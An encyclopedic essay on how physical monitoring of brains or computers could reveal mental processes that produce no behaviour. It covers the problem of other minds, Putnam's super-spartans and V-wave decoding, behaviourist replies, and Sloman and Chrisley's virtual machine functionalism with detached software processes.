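# Inferring unexpressed mental processes from physical monitoring

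## What is an unexpressed mental process?

An unexpressed mental process is a mental process that produces no speech, action or other outward behaviour while it runs. Examples include silent arithmetic and a headache that nobody hears about. To learn about such a process, an observer has to study its substrate, the physical material in which it runs, such as neurons in an animal or circuits in a computer. Physical monitoring is the recording of that material's internal states, as when a neurologist scans a silent patient's brain. How much these recordings can reveal about a hidden thought or pain depends partly on the instruments and partly on the answer to an older philosophical question of how anyone knows about other minds.

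### How people ordinarily know other minds

Most people usually know their own thoughts and feelings without inferring them from evidence, but they know other people's only through what those people say and do. Philosophers call this puzzle the problem of other minds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* sets out two standard answers to it.

The older answer is an argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill gave in 1865. Mill argued that each person knows from their own case that having feelings requires a certain sort of body, and that feelings cause certain acts and outward signs. Other people have such bodies and show such signs, so they probably have feelings too. Critics objected that this generalises from a single case and that nobody can check the conclusion, even in principle. Norman Malcolm, following Wittgenstein, went further and denied that anyone learns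 what pain is from their own case.

A more widely accepted answer today is inference to the best explanation. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain their observations better than any rival hypothesis does, and Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that belief in other minds is justified in the same way. The hypothesis that other people have inner mental states explains their behaviour better than, say, the hypothesis that God controls their movements. This argument doesn't require the other creature to resemble the person making the inference, so it can cover animals and people who behave very unusually. Andrew Melnyk replied in 1994 that gross behaviour alone is not enough evidence, and that people who reason this way also draw on what they know from their own case. He suspected that a complete answer would need more than one approach.

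Both arguments start from behaviour because, for nearly all of history, it was the only observable sign of another mind at work. Without it, Mill could point only to the resemblance between bodies, and Pargetter would have nothing to explain.

One version of the analogy relies much less on behaviour. Alec Hyslop pointed out that it is invalid to argue from like effects to like causes, since another person's wince might have a purely physical cause without any feeling. The valid principle is that like causes have like effects. If physical states of my body cause my mental states, then similar physical states in someone else should cause similar mental states in them. Physical monitoring could use this form of the argument directly, because its premises concern the inside of the body. However, someone has to decide which physical similarities count, and this is far from obvious when comparing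 a human brain with an octopus's brain or a computer.

An instrument that gave closer access to a person's mind would not remove the need for inference. The philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that even someone who shared another person's pain by telepathy would be having a pain of their own, and would still have to infer that the other person had one too.

### Withheld, blocked, unreportable, detached

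Processes go unexpressed for different reasons, and the reason affects how good the evidence for them can be.

A man who hides his back pain throughout a job interview is *withholding* it. People with enough motivation can do this even in excruciating pain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) points out, and skilled actors can show every sign of pain while feeling none. Hilary Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965) describes an extreme case, an imaginary community of "super-spartans" who suppress every wince and groan. In the ordinary case, the evidence of pain is still fairly good, because the man can admit to it afterwards, a doctor can look for an injury, and the effort of hiding it may show.

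A process is *blocked* when its subject would express it but cannot. A stroke in the brainstem can leave a person awake and thinking but almost completely paralysed, often able to move only their eyes and occasionally not even those. Unless the patient recovers, they will not be able to report afterwards what they were thinking. But the patient has a human brain, with which they spoke and moved normally until the stroke. If they can still hear, an investigator can ask them to imagine something and look for the effect in a recording, which then partly substitutes for speech.

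The man in the interview and the paralysed patient both know what they are feeling or thinking. To describe cases where people don't know this, it helps to use the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two meanings of "consciousness", from *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state. Block admits that he can't define it without circularity and can only give examples, such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. Access consciousness is the availability of a state's content for reasoning and for the rational control of speech and action. Daniel Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, highlights the word "poised" in Block's formal definition. Content is poised for these uses if, roughly, it is disposed to serve them, even if nobody puts it to use. A person hiding a pain can therefore have full access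 to it.

A mental process is *unreportable* if its subject cannot notice or describe it. Block's main example is blindsight. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex typically have blind areas in their field of view. If an experimenter flashes a line in one of those areas and asks what they saw, they answer "nothing", but some of them can reliably guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal when pressed. People with healthy brains show something similar. After counting the vowels in a list of words, they may later fail to recognise any of the words, but they are more likely to complete "rea-" as "reason" if "reason" was on the list.

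The guess and the completed word are behaviour. They are good evidence that the person took in information and that it had an effect, but much weaker evidence about experience. Block assumes that blindsight patients neither have access to the line nor experience it, though he notes that Colin McGinn has argued otherwise. The patient's answer of "nothing" doesn't settle this, because someone might give the same answer about an experience they could not access. Block thinks such experiences do occur elsewhere, for instance in some very brief visual memories. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, he describes a seemingly straightforward solution. Researchers would find the kind of neural activity that underlies experience in clear cases, where subjects are completely confident, and then look for the same kind in systems whose workings the subject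 cannot report. But the clear cases also involve access and report, so a recording made in them includes the neural activity behind both, and researchers have to work out which part belongs to the experience.

A process is *detached* if none of its content affects the system's outward behavior. The nearest clinical example is probably hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons disconnect one cerebral hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. If any mental process occurred in the disconnected hemisphere, it could not move a finger or influence the patient's guesses. The same arrangement is easy to create in software, because a program can run a calculation whose result never reaches the screen, a file or any other part of the program.

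Detached processes differ in kind from unreportable ones, and Ian Phillips's 2026 letter *In defense of a distinction* shows why. Liad Mudrik and colleagues had argued that Block's distinction is confused, and that a state with no possible influence on behaviour remains unconscious. Phillips replies that Block never needed such a state. Block claims that experience can occur without *access*, and content that is unavailable to reasoning may still influence behaviour in other ways. The idea that experience might occur with no possible influence on behaviour is much stronger, and much harder to get evidence for. An investigator studying a detached process cannot use even a forced guess, and has only the physical record and a theory, tested on other cases, about which physical processes are mental.

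### What makes a state mental

Even an investigator with a perfect recording would need to know what to look for in it, and that depends on what makes a state a pain or a belief. Functionalists hold that it is the state's causal relations to sensory inputs, other mental states and behaviour. On a deliberately simplified account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to stop, anxiety, and wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire prevents it, as with the man in the interview.

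Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, made the idea more exact. He modelled an organism as a probabilistic automaton, an abstract machine with a table of rules. Each rule has roughly this form: in state *S*ᵢ, on receiving input *I*ⱼ, go to state *S*ₖ and produce output *O*ₗ, with some probability. The table defines the states only by their relations to inputs, outputs and each other. Believing that it will rain, for example, might be a state that leads to taking an umbrella only in combination with wanting to stay dry. Putnam hypothesised that a creature capable of pain has a table of the right kind, including something like an ordering of preferences, an ability to learn from experience and sensors that normally signal damage. Such a creature is in pain when, and only when, it receives certain inputs. Outputs help to determine what kind of table the creature has, but whether it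 is in pain on a given occasion depends on the input, so it could be in pain and do nothing.

Because the table doesn't specify what the states consist of, different materials could realise the same state. This is multiple realizability, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes as the claim that the same mental state might go with one type of physical state in a human and another in a Martian or a robot. Putnam's example was the octopus, which he was certain could feel pain. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one psychological state, perhaps hunger, has a different physical basis in octopuses and in mammals. He argued that similar behaviour in two systems is a reason to suspect similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details.

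Functionalism allows for mental processes in substrates unlike a brain. It also means that a physical pattern that marks pain in people may not mark pain in other systems, and that the absence of this pattern in an octopus would prove little about whether it feels pain. Human recordings would be easier to interpret under the rival identity thesis, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of neural state. The usual objection to this thesis is that it seems to rule out pain in any creature whose brain differs enough from ours.

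A running chess program illustrates the gap between role and material. Its programmer talks about threats, sacrifices and candidate moves, none of which are terms of physics. Yet a low score for a line of play that loses the queen does cause the program to output a different move. The program is a virtual machine, a system of interacting processes that hardware implements but people describe in non-physical terms. It can run on a laptop or a phone, with different electrical events in each. Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley have used virtual machines to argue that a mental process could run without affecting behaviour at all.

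### What the instruments record

All of the instruments record physical quantities, but with very different precision. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds. It divides the brain into blocks, typically two or three millimetres on a side, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. It is therefore fairly good at showing where activity rises but poor at showing exactly when. EEG uses electrodes on the scalp to track changes in voltage within milliseconds, but each electrode picks up the summed activity of enormous numbers of neurons, blurred by the skull, so the source is usually uncertain by a centimetre or more.

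Fine electrodes implanted in the brain can record each impulse from single neurons, but they require surgery and often cover a few hundred neurons or fewer, out of about 86 billion.

A computer's memory trace is a log of the values that a program holds in memory at each step. It can be exact and, for a small enough program, complete. An engineer can also stop the program, run it again from the same starting point, or change a single value and see the effect. Nobody can do that with a human brain. For a small program, the practical obstacles mostly disappear, leaving mainly the problem of how to interpret the trace.

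### Three things to detect

"Detecting a hidden mental process" can mean finding out that a process is running, that it is conscious, or what its content is. A method that can do one of these may not be able to do the others.

When a blindsight patient correctly guesses "vertical", the guess shows that visual processing took place and something of what it represented. Block interprets this as processing without experience. By contrast, a person who wakes remembering only *that* they were dreaming is sure they had an experience but doesn't know its content. An engineer can establish which moves the chess program is evaluating, and in what order, but hardly anyone would take the log as evidence that the program has experiences.

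Detecting activity is also not enough to show that a mental process is running. Living brains are active under deep anaesthesia, and a computer is active whenever it is switched on. The investigator has to show that the activity is organised in a way that is mental according to some theory, and theories differ on which kinds of organisation qualify. This matters more in some cases than in others. Nobody doubts that the man in the interview is awake and conscious, so a scan would only have to show whether he is in pain. For a severed hemisphere, all three questions are open.

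## Can a claim about hidden pain be tested?

In the mid-twentieth century, some philosophers thought that the idea of a pain with no connection to behaviour made no sense. If they were right, there would be no such pain for an instrument to detect. Putnam attacked this view in "Brains and Behavior", which he read at a scientific meeting in December 1961. He argued that completely hidden pain is possible and that scientists could get good evidence of it by examining the brain.

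### What "pain" means

Putnam attacked logical behaviourism, the view that the meaning of a statement about a mind ties it to statements about actual or possible behaviour. He traced this view to the Vienna positivists of about 1930, who modelled it on Whitehead and Russell's treatment of numbers as constructions out of sets, in which the number two is the set of all two-membered sets. The positivists hoped to treat pains and thoughts as constructions out of behaviour in the same way.

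Rudolf Carnap's version rested on verificationism, the doctrine that a claim means something only if some possible observation would count for or against it. As Owens (2014) explains, Carnap thought "Mr A is excited" would be meaningless if it described a private inner event. He took it to mean that A's body has a physical structure that disposes him to react in certain ways, such as answering questions vehemently. Similarly, to call a wooden support firm is to say that its structure keeps it from bending much under a light load.

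Mathematicians did reduce numbers to sets, but nobody ever produced the corresponding reduction of minds to behaviour. By 1961, Putnam believed, no philosopher still expected a full translation. Many accepted two weaker theses:

1. Some statements about behaviour follow from statements about minds because of what the mental words mean. For example, "John is in pain" might entail that John will normally wince or groan.
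2. These entailments may not add up to a translation, but only for superficial reasons, such as the greater ambiguity of talk about minds.

Putnam rejected both because he thought "pain" works rather like the name of a disease. Doctors originally identified polio by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus, they concluded that some patients with every symptom had never had polio. This would be a strange conclusion if "polio" had simply meant the symptoms. If the word changed its meaning when the virus was discovered, as a philosopher could insist, then earlier doctors who suspected that a virus caused polio would have been wrong, because the word still covered some cases without one. Any doctor who wondered whether a patient with all the textbook symptoms really had polio would also have been contradicting himself.

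Putnam preferred to say that the name of a disease means whatever disease is normally responsible for certain symptoms. This definition also fits multiple sclerosis, whose cause nobody knew. If researchers traced it to a virus, they could then find people who had the disease without the usual symptoms, or discover that its symptoms were quite different in a colder climate.

On this account, pain is the state that normally causes winces, groans and complaints, and a cause can occur without its usual effects. Still, if human beings showed no outward signs of pain, it might be impossible to teach a child the word. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes a passage in which Wittgenstein raises this possibility. Putnam agreed that talk about pain, as we know it, has preconditions of this kind, but denied that pain itself has them.

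### Super-spartans and X-worlders

A behaviourist might accept that pain is a cause and still hold that it must *normally* show in some way. Putnam begins his answer with the super-spartans, imagined people who, for ideological reasons and after years of training, suppress every wince and groan. They dislike pain as much as anyone, and will admit to being in agony in a pleasant, even voice.

*Some objections to behaviorism* lists three connections a behaviourist can still point to in the super-spartans: they talk about their pain, their young children cry before they have learned not to, and their pains have the usual causes. Putnam removes all three. He first supposes that, after millions of years, the children are born speaking the adult language, knowing the multiplication table and believing that one mustn't show pain, so even newborns don't cry. He then imagines a species that feels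 pain only in a magnetic field that does its members no detectable damage. Finally, he imagines an "X-world" whose inhabitants have stopped admitting to pain at all and pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder may still think, "If it goes on one minute longer I shall scream," and then worry about disgracing the family.

If this story is coherent, both theses are false. Pain produces behaviour only together with beliefs, desires and attitudes, so the statement that someone is in pain doesn't alone entail anything about what they will do, or even what they will "normally" do.

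However, the story covers only some hidden processes, because X-worlders know about the pain they are withholding. Putnam thought that anyone in severe pain knows it. He accepted that a man can have polio without knowing it, but held that any situation the man cannot tell apart from being in pain counts as being in pain. Someone who thinks, as Ned Block does, that people can have experiences they cannot report would need a different argument.

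### Spikes and V-waves

The behaviourist then objects that nobody could ever distinguish X-worlders from people who really have no idea what pain is, so the hypothesis that X-worlders feel pain is untestable, and therefore meaningless or at least absurd. Putnam doubted that an untestable claim has to be meaningless, but he didn't rely on that doubt. He pointed out that the story rules out only tests based on overt behaviour, and observers could still examine the X-worlders' brains. McGinn, in *Behaviorism Re-Refuted*, distinguishes knowing a mental state by observation from knowing it by observing behaviour, since someone might know it by observing the brain instead.

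Putnam's first suggestion is deliberately simple. Suppose that electrical instruments detect a characteristic "spike" in the human brain whenever a person feels pain, and only then. If the X-worlders are human, a scientist who detects the same spikes in their brains can conclude that they are in pain.

Putnam admitted that this wouldn't convince anyone. The scientist has established the correlation in normal human beings, and the X-worlders' behaviour is a reason to suspect that they aren't normal. To check the correlation in their case, the scientist would need to know independently when they were in pain, which they never reveal. Testing more normal people would not help. A spike is also so simple that almost anything might cause it.

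In his second suggestion, scientists discover a new kind of wave from human brains, the "V-wave", and find a fairly simple way to decode it into sentences. They confirm with ordinary people that the decoded sentences match what those people are thinking. They then apply the same method to the X-worlders and again get coherent English.

This is much better evidence, because coherent English is very unlikely to appear by accident. Suppose there are 26 wave shapes and each stands for one letter. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to match shapes with letters, and about 3 × 10¹⁴¹ possible strings of 100 letters. Even if 10⁵⁰ of those strings made sense, the chance that at least one matching would turn a random string into sense would be less than 1 in 10⁶⁴. The scientists also can't choose a matching to suit the X-worlders, because they have already fixed it using other people.

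The calculation depends on the decoding method being simple, as Putnam stipulated. Someone who could choose a new matching for every position in the string could make it read as anything. Wittgenstein gives a similar example in *Philosophical Investigations*, in which two people yell and stamp their feet in a way that suitable rules would translate into a game of chess. He asks what right anyone would have to say they were playing a game.

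Chance is therefore a poor explanation of the V-waves. Putnam thought the only likely explanation left was that the waves carry the X-worlders' thoughts, as they do in other people. He considered this ordinary scientific verification, like identifying cadmium in the sun without going there to heat a sample. The waves in effect give us the X-worlders' own reports of pain, which, unlike the super-spartans, they would not give willingly.

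### Could the waves be fake?

Putnam argued that scientists have to rule out the reasonable alternatives to a hypothesis, not every ridiculous one. A determined behaviourist could claim, for example, that the X-worlders are playing a joke on us by producing misleading V-waves at will. Putnam conceded that this might be somewhat plausible if their brains were very different from ours. But suppose that their brains are like ours, and that scientists can tell what a human brain looks like when its owner is in pain and pretending not to be. If the X-worlders' brains look like that, everything fits the simple hypothesis that their brains work as ours do. The joke hypothesis requires them to produce V-waves in some quite different way, which its defender can't specify.

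The behaviourist also objects that Putnam has quietly redefined "pain". Putnam seems to assume that anyone whose brain is in the same state as that of a human in pain must also be in pain. If no evidence would make him give up this principle, he has made it true by definition.

Putnam replied by describing evidence that would make him give up the claim that X-worlders have hidden pain. Suppose scientists detect "W-waves", which come from X-worlders but not from ordinary humans. These also decode easily into English, and in them the X-worlders gloat that the Earthlings have mistaken the V-waves for their real thoughts, and that they have no pains and are only pretending to hide them. Putnam says scientists would then at least doubt that the correlations found in humans held for X-worlders. They might even decide that X-worlders don't think with their brains alone.

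Scientists checked the V-waves against the thoughts of people who could confirm them. They cannot check the W-waves this way, and the only evidence for the W-waves is their coherence, so the W-waves may be the joke. Putnam didn't need to settle this, because a good reason for doubt is enough to show that his principle isn't a definition.

Putnam regarded a much weaker claim as necessarily true: an organism in the same state as a human being in pain *in all relevant respects* is in pain. This tautology doesn't identify the relevant respects, so Putnam added a rule of method for applying it. If an organism matches a human being in pain in every respect known to be relevant, and there is no reason to suspect that other relevant respects exist, investigators shouldn't postulate any.

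The rule seems right. No evidence could convince a doctor who refused to believe that a new patient was in pain because the patient might differ from everyone else in some unknown way. But the X-worlders are a harder case than Putnam allowed. In his story, their babies, unlike human babies, are born with a language and political opinions, so investigators already have some reason to suspect that their brains differ from ours. The difference may not matter, since it concerns how beliefs get into the brain, and the adults might think and feel in the ordinary way. To judge this, investigators need a theory of which brain features pain depends on, and they can only have built that theory by studying creatures that show or report their pain.

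### If the reason lapsed

Some philosophers think that Putnam's examples do not refute behaviourism. Stout, in *Behaviourism*, points out that a person can be *disposed* to behave in a certain way without ever doing so. Super-spartans have a reason to repress their pain behaviour, and if that reason lapsed they would scream and writhe. Stout thinks this disposition is all a behaviourist needs. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* similarly argues that behaviourists have typically claimed only that a mental state makes *some* discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave.

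Putnam's text gives this reply some support. The X-worlder who thinks that another minute will make them scream seems to have a strong disposition to scream. Putnam also describes a super-spartan who converts to our way of life, starts to show pain normally, and says that his pains are no more intense than before. Putnam used the convert to argue against behaviourists who require actual, untrained pain responses, since it would be absurd if one man's conversion justified attributing pain to his whole species, but Stout can say that the others had the disposition all along.

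He extends the point to a medical case. Suppose an anaesthetist gives a patient one drug that paralyses and another that destroys memory, but nothing that prevents pain. The patient can't scream during the operation or complain afterwards. Yet neither paralysis nor amnesia alone would remove the pain, so it is hard to see why the combination should. Stout thinks a behaviourist can agree. A sugar cube wrapped in cellophane is still soluble, though it won't dissolve until someone unwraps it. Likewise, the patient is disposed to scream if screaming is appropriate and possible.

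However, the words "appropriate and possible" change what an investigator has to find out. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, distinguishes dispositions from capacities. Roughly, a list of conditionals about inputs and outputs specifies a disposition:

If input *i* occurs, the system produces output *o*.

For a capacity, the conditionals also mention internal states:

If the system is in internal state *s* and input *i* occurs, it produces output *o*.

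For a human being, *s* would include working muscles and suitable beliefs and desires. By Block's definitions, a paralysed patient or an X-worlder with no disposition to scream may still have the capacity to scream.

The capacity to scream can't be the same thing as pain, because a good actor who feels fine would also scream if he wanted people to think he was in agony. The behaviourist has to say that the X-worlder would scream if he had no desire to hide pain or to fake it, and this explains one mental state by mentioning others. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised this problem for behaviourism in general. In Owens's version, a person who believes it is raining will take an umbrella unless they want to get wet. If the behaviourist then explains wanting to get wet as a disposition to go out in the rain without an umbrella, the analysis amounts to saying that the person is disposed to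 take one unless they aren't.

Stout's later answer, as Owens describes it, is to stop analysing mental states one at a time. On this view, pain, shame at showing it and a normal wish to avoid injury together go with one way of behaving, and the same attitudes without pain go with another. This avoids the circle, but it gives an observer little help with an X-worlder whose shame never lapses, because nobody will see the behaviour that would distinguish the two cases. The investigator can try to convert an X-worlder and watch what happens, or look in the brain for evidence of the disposition. Stout's behaviourism is therefore compatible with Putnam's experiment, though he and Putnam disagree about what it would detect.

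Gilbert Ryle, whom many textbooks treat as the leading logical behaviourist, was further from the view Putnam attacked. Owens quotes Ryle's account of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. This person is prone to skate warily and warn others, but also to dwell on imagined disasters and to have certain feelings. Putnam's X-worlder, who silently thinks about screaming, manifests an inner disposition of this kind. Ryle could accept the X-worlders without much difficulty, but only because he didn't require all the relevant dispositions to show in public behaviour.

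Ryle would have objected to Putnam's comparison of pain with diseases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he rejected the idea that mental words name hidden processes, whether neural or immaterial. People describe each other's minds correctly every day, and Ryle thought this would be a mystery if the truth of their descriptions depended on events they couldn't observe. Putnam's polio example answers this fairly well. Doctors usually diagnosed the disease correctly before anyone knew about the virus, because the virus normally caused symptoms they could see.

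Wittgenstein's remark that "an 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria" is often quoted in this debate, but *Wittgenstein on Inner Processes and Outward Criteria* (1977) warns that many philosophers have probably misunderstood it. The remark has at least two possible readings. On one, every inner process needs an outward sign each time it occurs. This would make the X-worlders' pain impossible, and anyone defending this reading would have to refute Putnam's polio comparison. On another, people need outward criteria only to give words like "pain" a use, which Putnam can accept. His scientists learned to read V-waves by comparing them with people's reports of their thoughts. Without those reports, the waves from the X-world would have been no easier to interpret than the spikes.

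### A creature with neither a human brain nor a human language

Putnam's X-worlders are unusually easy to study because they probably have human brains and their V-waves decode into a language we already speak.

Suppose the creatures had human brains but no language. Investigators would have nothing to decode into sentences and would again have to rely on spikes and other physical similarities, though they might find a great many of these. If such a creature's brain matched that of a suffering person in every respect known to matter, Putnam's rule would apply, and the case for pain would be fairly strong.

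Decoding English from a device without a human brain would be less helpful than it sounds, because the device might be replaying someone else's words. Block imagines a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that a person could type in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it repeats the search using the whole exchange so far. Its replies always make sense, but Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers did all the thinking. If waves from an unfamiliar device decoded into "this pain is intolerable", investigators could dismiss chance, but they would still have to find out how the device produced the sentence.

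A Martian might have neither advantage. Putnam himself wondered how anyone could recognise a Martian's natural response to pain. Avoidance, the obvious candidate, isn't specific to pain, because creatures also avoid things that disgust, frighten or bore them. Investigators also could not decode the Martian's thoughts as they decoded the X-worlders'. Wittgenstein says that an explorer in a strange country would interpret an unknown language by reference to the behaviour that human beings have in common. He then imagines a people whose sounds have no regular connection with their actions, and concludes that we could not call this a language. The explorer would have even less to go on with a Martian who kept every sign of its thoughts to itself. Signals from its brain might have a complicated structure, and some of them might regularly follow burns or cuts, but this would be far from enough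 to translate them.

Putnam's rule tells investigators not to invent unknown differences when all the known relevant ones are absent. It doesn't help here because the Martian differs from us in countless known ways, and the difficulty is deciding which ones matter. In a footnote, Putnam suggested comparing functional organisation, and added that it could lead to almost any overt behaviour, depending on the circumstances. Investigators might therefore look for a state with the causal role of pain, including a tendency to make the Martian pull away. If they found one, they would have a respectable argument that the Martian was in pain. They would also have found a suppressed tendency to act, which is what Stout says pain is.

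The case is harder if even this tendency is missing. Stout doubts that such a creature could be in pain, because extreme pain is unbearable, and being unable to bear something is a disposition to behave in certain ways. But a creature might desperately want a feeling to stop and be unable to do anything about it, and as Putnam noted, a desire isn't behaviour any more than a pain is. Galen Strawson's "Weather Watchers" are roughly like this. They moved about when they were young but then took root, and they now observe the weather and have beliefs and feelings about it, but are constitutionally incapable of any behaviour. Stout accepts that a behaviourist has to explain why this story doesn't make sense, and calls this a major challenge. An investigator couldn't make a Weather Watcher respond by removing a motive for hiding its feelings or a paralysing drug, because neither is present.

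## Could a mental process run with no effect on behaviour?

Engineers can build at least a simple version of a Weather Watcher by running a program whose results are never used. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who works on artificial intelligence, and Ron Chrisley used cases like this in their 2003 paper *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* to argue that functionalism, properly stated, allows for detached mental processes.

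### One state or many

Under Putnam's table of rules, an organism is in one state at a time, and that state has no parts. Sloman and Chrisley call this kind of theory atomic state functionalism. Suppose a man has toothache while he adds up a bill. He is in a single state, say *S*₄₁₇. When he finishes the sum and the tooth still hurts, he moves to another state, *S*₉₂, and nothing in the table corresponds to the toothache that continued throughout. Brown, in *Functionalism and Sensations*, lists this failure to distinguish a person's simultaneous mental states among the objections with which Ned Block and Jerry Fodor defeated the early, table-based form of functionalism.

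The table also becomes very large. If a mind had just twenty parts, each either on or off, its table would need 2²⁰ states, or about a million. The toothache would be on in half of them.

Sloman and Chrisley's alternative is virtual machine functionalism, which holds that a mind has many sub-states at once, just as a laptop can check spelling while playing music and downloading a file. Each sub-state has its own causes and effects, and any of them may influence the others. Some change many times a second and others hardly ever. The man's toothache is then one sub-state, which persists while the sub-states involved in adding up come and go.

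Virtual machine functionalism makes it much easier to describe a hidden process. Suppose a machine has a visible part with 10 possible states and a hidden part with 50, and the hidden part never influences the visible part or the machine's outputs. The whole machine has 500 possible states, but someone who could only supply inputs and watch outputs could predict every output with a table of 10 states and would have no reason to add the rest. A virtual machine functionalist would still count the hidden part's 50 states, because they cause one another.

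### Restricted and unrestricted versions

Sloman and Chrisley distinguish two versions of their theory. *Restricted* virtual machine functionalism requires every sub-state to be affected by the whole system's inputs and to affect its outputs, at least indirectly. *Unrestricted* virtual machine functionalism drops this requirement. A sub-state still needs causal relations, since these make it the state it is, but they may all be with other states inside the system.

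The restricted version is closer to what most functionalists have said. Block remarks in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists and behaviourists need not differ much in spirit; the unrestricted version makes them differ more.

Sloman and Chrisley's examples are detached to different degrees. One is a process that collects statistics nobody reads. For example, a program might count how often each part of a computer system runs and store the totals in a file that no person or program ever opens. Outside events affect these totals, which have no effect outside the system.

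A subsystem that plays chess with itself can be even more isolated. Once started, it needs no input, and nobody learns the result. Inside it, a threat to the queen still causes a defensive move. If an engineer watched a few sensible games on a display and then unplugged it, it would be strange to conclude that the program had stopped playing.

Other processes are only partly detached. A reasoner might pass on its conclusions to the rest of the system without passing on its reasons. The system then acts on the conclusion, so an observer can tell that something produced it, but several different chains of reasoning could have led to the same action. People seem to do this too. Strawson, in *Mental Reality*, describes someone who is stuck on a logical problem, goes on holiday, spends every day swimming and walking without giving it a thought, and comes back able to see which premise was wrong.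 It is natural to suppose that they worked something out in the meantime, though they can't say how. (Strawson himself has doubts about calling this a mental process, for reasons that also bear on the chess program.)

The last example is a self-monitor, a process that tracks the rest of the system. Its states change too fast to report. If it went through a thousand states a second and its owner spoke three words a second, more than three hundred states would pass during each word. Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* makes a similar point about watching swirling rapids or trees in the wind. A person can report any one detail, but they are aware of far more than they could convey by speech or any other movement, because their muscles can't transmit information quickly enough.

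A state can also control a system's behaviour while being inaccessible to the system's self-monitoring. Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, mention detectors that guide very fast movements and whose states may leave no record for later inspection. Such states can't be reported, but they still affect behaviour, since a fault in one would, for example, make a hand miss a ball.

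### Why would evolution produce one?

Natural selection can favour a process only through its effects on survival and reproduction. A mental process with no effect on behaviour would use energy without helping with either, so it seems that evolution should never have produced one.

Sloman and Chrisley reply that such a process could be a side effect of something useful. Blood, for example, is red because haemoglobin is red, and animals have haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, whether or not the colour benefits them. They also suggest that a process might begin with no function and acquire one later, when another part of the system starts to use its results. Until then it would run without affecting behaviour.

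Natural selection has no foresight, so usefulness to an animal's remote descendants doesn't explain why a mental process with no effect on behaviour survives in the meantime. The process must either be a side effect or use so little energy that selection doesn't remove it. This probably rules out very large processes of this kind in animals. The human brain accounts for around a fifth of the body's energy use at rest, and a mutation that removed a large subsystem with no effect on behaviour would save the animal a good deal of food.

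However, selection acts on abilities, and it can favour an ability that is not useful every time it is used. Sloman gives the example of learning to think about numbers, which he calls a non-behavioural competence because it can have specific effects on behaviour but need not. If counting helps people to share food and plan journeys, evolution can favour the capacity for it, and the same people can also do sums in their heads that they forget without ever acting on them.

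The objection concerns only what evolution is likely to have produced. It doesn't show that detached mental processes are impossible, and it doesn't apply to a machine designed to have one.

### Heat and delay

Any process running in a physical system leaves some trace. On a computer with a single processor, programs take turns running, so a detached chess program uses time that the others could have used. If it gets a fifth of the processor's time, a task that would have taken 8 seconds takes 10, and someone with a stopwatch could notice.

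Strictly speaking, the chess program does then affect behaviour, because the computer answers more slowly. But the content of the chess makes no difference. A program that searched for prime numbers or repeatedly counted to a million would cause the same delay if it took the same share of the computer's time. This is why the definition of a detached process refers to its content.

On parallel hardware, even the delay may disappear. If the chess program has its own processor and memory, the other programs run at full speed, and perhaps the only trace is the extra energy used, which shows up as heat or on the electricity bill. The brain is much more like parallel hardware than a single processor, and its total energy use changes little between rest and hard thinking, so a small detached process would be very hard to notice in the total.

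Finer measurements can sometimes reveal more. Cryptographers have recovered secret keys from tiny variations in the time or power that a chip uses. But they knew which algorithm the chip was running and needed only to find the key. Someone who knows only that a machine is warmer than expected can't tell whether it is playing chess or has a faulty fan. To find out, they would have to examine the machine's internal states in detail and work backwards to the program, a process engineers call "decompiling".

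### What the designer knows

A designer can know that the chess program is running without decompiling anything. Imagine two sealed computers that respond identically. One runs the detached chess program, and the other instead contains a small heater that uses exactly as much electricity. An outside observer can't tell which is which, because the program has almost no effects to infer it from. The engineer who built them can, because she knows what she put in each one. Sloman points out that designers can derive theories about unobservable processes in a virtual machine from the way they designed it.

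The designer can also test the program before detaching it. If it plays sensible chess with a display attached, and unplugging the display changes nothing in the part that chooses the moves, we have excellent reason to think it keeps playing.

Designers can be wrong about which processes their systems are running, and are especially likely to be wrong about processes that have no effect on behaviour. Compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, often save time by removing calculations whose results the program never uses. A programmer might start a chess program that has no output and believe that a game is in progress when the compiler has deleted the code that plays it. Adding an instruction to print the moves would be a poor check, because the program would then use the results and the compiler would keep the calculation. The programmer would do better to read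 the compiled instructions, or to inspect the computer's memory from outside while the program runs.

Even a designer who has made these checks knows only that the machine is playing chess, not whether this is a mental process. Nobody designed the human brain, so neuroscientists have to work out its organisation by studying the brain itself.

### The Weather Watchers' desires

Few people would say that the chess program, though real, has a mind. Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers have rich mental lives by stipulation. In his description, quoted in Atheist Ethicist's blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), they have desires and understand that they live in an objective world of things in space, but they aren't even *disposed* to behave.

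Milligan (2007) explains in *Whimsical Desires* that Strawson's target was "neobehaviourism", which treats desires as inseparable from dispositions to public action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes a simple theory of this sort, on which Janet can want a mango but stay at home, because she would get one if it were more convenient. No change in convenience would lead a Weather Watcher who wants rain to act. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the Weather Watchers story shows that a disposition to act is not the core of wanting, but he is less impressed by Strawson's own proposal, which ties wanting closely to pleasant and unpleasant experience.

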